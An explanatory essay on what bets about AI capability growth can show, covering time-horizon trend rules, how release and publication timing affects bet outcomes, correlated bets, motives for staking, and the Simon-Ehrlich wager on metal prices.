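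In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepted that all exponential growth ends but objected to assuming that it ends just when someone analyses it. He compared Ge and colleagues' curve to official forecasts of solar power, which predicted a levelling off year after year while installations kept growing. Without a good model of what drives a trend, he would expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Under one version of this rule, a trend that has lasted *T* years has a probability of *T* / (*T* + *t*) of lasting another *t* years. AI's rapid growth began around 2019, so by this rule the chance in 2026 of it ending within two years was 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

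Under this rule, another year of growth hardly reduces the risk of a stall. After eight years, the chance that the trend ends within the next two is still 1 − 8/10, or 20%. The result also depends heavily on when the trend started. If reasoning models began a new trend in September 2024, it was about 20 months old when Alexander wrote in May 2026, and its chance of ending within two years was about 55%. The disagreement with Ge and colleagues is largely about which start date to use.

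Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested rival curves more fairly, by fitting them to earlier models and checking their predictions for later ones. On three of four measures, including METR's horizon, two separate trends described the data best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did about as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate. None of the eight curves it tested was an S-curve. The results are strong evidence that growth sped up, and they point to the same cause that Ge and colleagues identified, but they don't show how long reasoning will keep producing gains. Fithian criticised how METR's method treats short tasks but didn't dispute the exponential growth. The method doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't build in that growth.

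### Release dates

The record moves in steps because companies release models on their own schedules, so the trend can look very different depending on whether a deadline falls before or after a release.

Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November, the horizon was doubling about every ten months, slower than Ben's pace. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out later in November, it was doubling every 3.3 months, faster than Ana's pace.

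The outcome of a bet can also depend on when somebody publishes the measurement. METR added Opus 4.5 to its results on 19 December. A bet on whether the highest published horizon would pass 4 hours by the end of 2025 would have been decided 12 days before the deadline. METR's results for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, two other models from late 2025, didn't appear until February.

People also need time to judge new models. *November Inflection* (2026), a post on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes that month's models as a turning point and suggests that the Christmas break reinforced it by giving busy people time to try them. It quotes another programmer, Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025 without realising it. A bet on whether programmers found AI good enough might have had different results in early December and in February, even with the same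 models on sale.

Bettors can reduce the problem by counting every model released before the deadline and allowing a few months afterward to measure them. They can also settle the bet using a line fitted through several records, as Manifold's doubling-time market does. For one of its tests, Epoch AI drew straight lines between successive records instead of keeping the old value until the next release, because that would automatically make more frequent releases look like faster progress.

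### Ten bets on the same models

If one win has a likelihood ratio of 3.8, three independent wins have a combined ratio of 3.8³, or about 55 to 1, and ten have a ratio of roughly 600,000 to 1. A single year of coding bets doesn't justify that much confidence, because most of the bets depend on the same few models and so aren't independent.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) measured how much different benchmarks have in common. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single number for each model's general capability. That number accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

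These figures probably overstate how much bets on the same year depend on each other. The models span several years, and newer ones are better at nearly everything, which produces a high correlation even if each year's surprises are unrelated. SWE-bench Verified was also an exception. It did not help predict the horizon, and Anthropic's models did better on it than their general capability suggested.

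Still, even moderate dependence removes most of the benefit of extra bets. If the errors in any two bets have a correlation of *r*, then *n* bets are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, ten bets are worth about 1.2. Winning all ten would then move an even prior to about 83%, instead of the 79% from one win. More bets of the same kind would hardly help, since even a thousand are worth no more than 1.25.

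Models from the same developer can also share measurement errors. A commenter in *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* noticed that uneven results on long tasks were typical of Claude models but mostly absent from GPT models. If this unevenness inflates one Claude model's horizon, it may inflate the next one's too.

Bets on different things give better evidence about the trend than bets on similar things. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, revenue was far above the median forecast while the SWE-bench Verified score was below it, so the two results clearly didn't reflect the same surprise. Repeating one good bet over several years would also help, though it takes longer.

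### What a stake reveals

The likelihood ratio depends on the bet's terms and the rival predictions, not on the amount of money staked. A large stake may show that someone is sincere, but people also bet for other reasons.

Publicity can be a reason to bet. Suppose a columnist stakes $1,000 at even odds and values the attention from the bet at $500. The columnist breaks even with a 25% chance of winning, so their willingness to bet doesn't show that they expect to win.

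People can bet on AI succeeding as insurance, even if they think it will probably fail. A programmer who fears losing work to AI may value a dollar twice as much in a future where AI codes well. For that programmer, a contract that pays $1 if AI succeeds is worth about 60 cents even at a 43% chance of success, because the possible 40-cent gain, counted double, balances the possible 60-cent loss (0.43 × 2 × 40 cents ≈ 0.57 × 60 cents).

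People also choose whether to bet. Suppose a group's estimates of Ana's chance of winning are spread evenly between 30% and 90%. If she offers even money, only the third who put her chance below 50% will bet against her. Their average estimate is 40%, compared with 60% for the whole group. Treating her opponents as typical would make the group seem much more sceptical than it is.

The size of a stake can change for reasons unrelated to the question. The economist Julian Simon proposed a $10,000 bet on the price of raw materials. After the biologist Paul Ehrlich and two colleagues agreed, Simon cut it to $1,000, saying that the principle mattered, not the amount, according to Human Progress' *Luck or insight*. Ehrlich's side complained about the reduction, though it saved them more than $5,000 when they lost.

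### The winner of another decade

Simon and Ehrlich's 1980 bet is probably the best-known wager between two views of the future. Ehrlich, the author of *The Population Bomb*, expected a growing population to deplete the planet's resources and drive prices up. Simon thought people would respond to shortages by finding new supplies and substitutes, which would bring prices back down. He let Ehrlich choose the materials and the period, and Ehrlich chose $200 each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten over ten years.

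Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) explains that the loser owed the inflation-adjusted change in price, so the payment showed how far prices had moved as well as in which direction. All five metals had become cheaper by 1990, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Nickel and chromium had fallen only slightly, and both would have been above their starting prices if the bet had ended a year earlier.

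Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, re-ran the bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 periods. The period he chose was among the 15 worst for him, and 1998 to 2008 would have been his best.

The 99 periods overlap heavily, though, so they are much weaker evidence than 99 separate bets. The data contain only about 11 non-overlapping decades, so Ehrlich's 61.6% share has a standard error of about 15 percentage points and is compatible with even odds.

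Others got different answers by changing the terms. Human Progress measured prices in hours of work instead of dollars and extended the data to 2019, and Simon then won 54.2% of the periods. The original contract was void if the United States was at war on the final date, and leaving out periods that ended in war years, on a broad definition of war, raised Simon's share to 69.9%. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) treated the five metals as an investment portfolio and found that Ehrlich should have won more often than not if he had chosen the portfolio carefully.

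Simon's win was thus weak evidence for his larger view, though many people have treated it as much stronger. If metal prices have no long-run trend, he would win in about half of all decades. If growing scarcity would let Ehrlich win in 70% of them, Simon would win in 30%. His victory therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.7, which raises a 50% prior that there is no trend to about 63%.

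A longer bet would have reduced the problem but not removed it. In *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, Kirchner imagines the two men betting in 1900 on prices in 2024. Simon would have been clearly ahead for the first 99 years. But by 2024, only copper and nickel were cheaper than in 1900, a shift Kirchner attributes largely to Chinese demand in the 2000s and the war in Ukraine.
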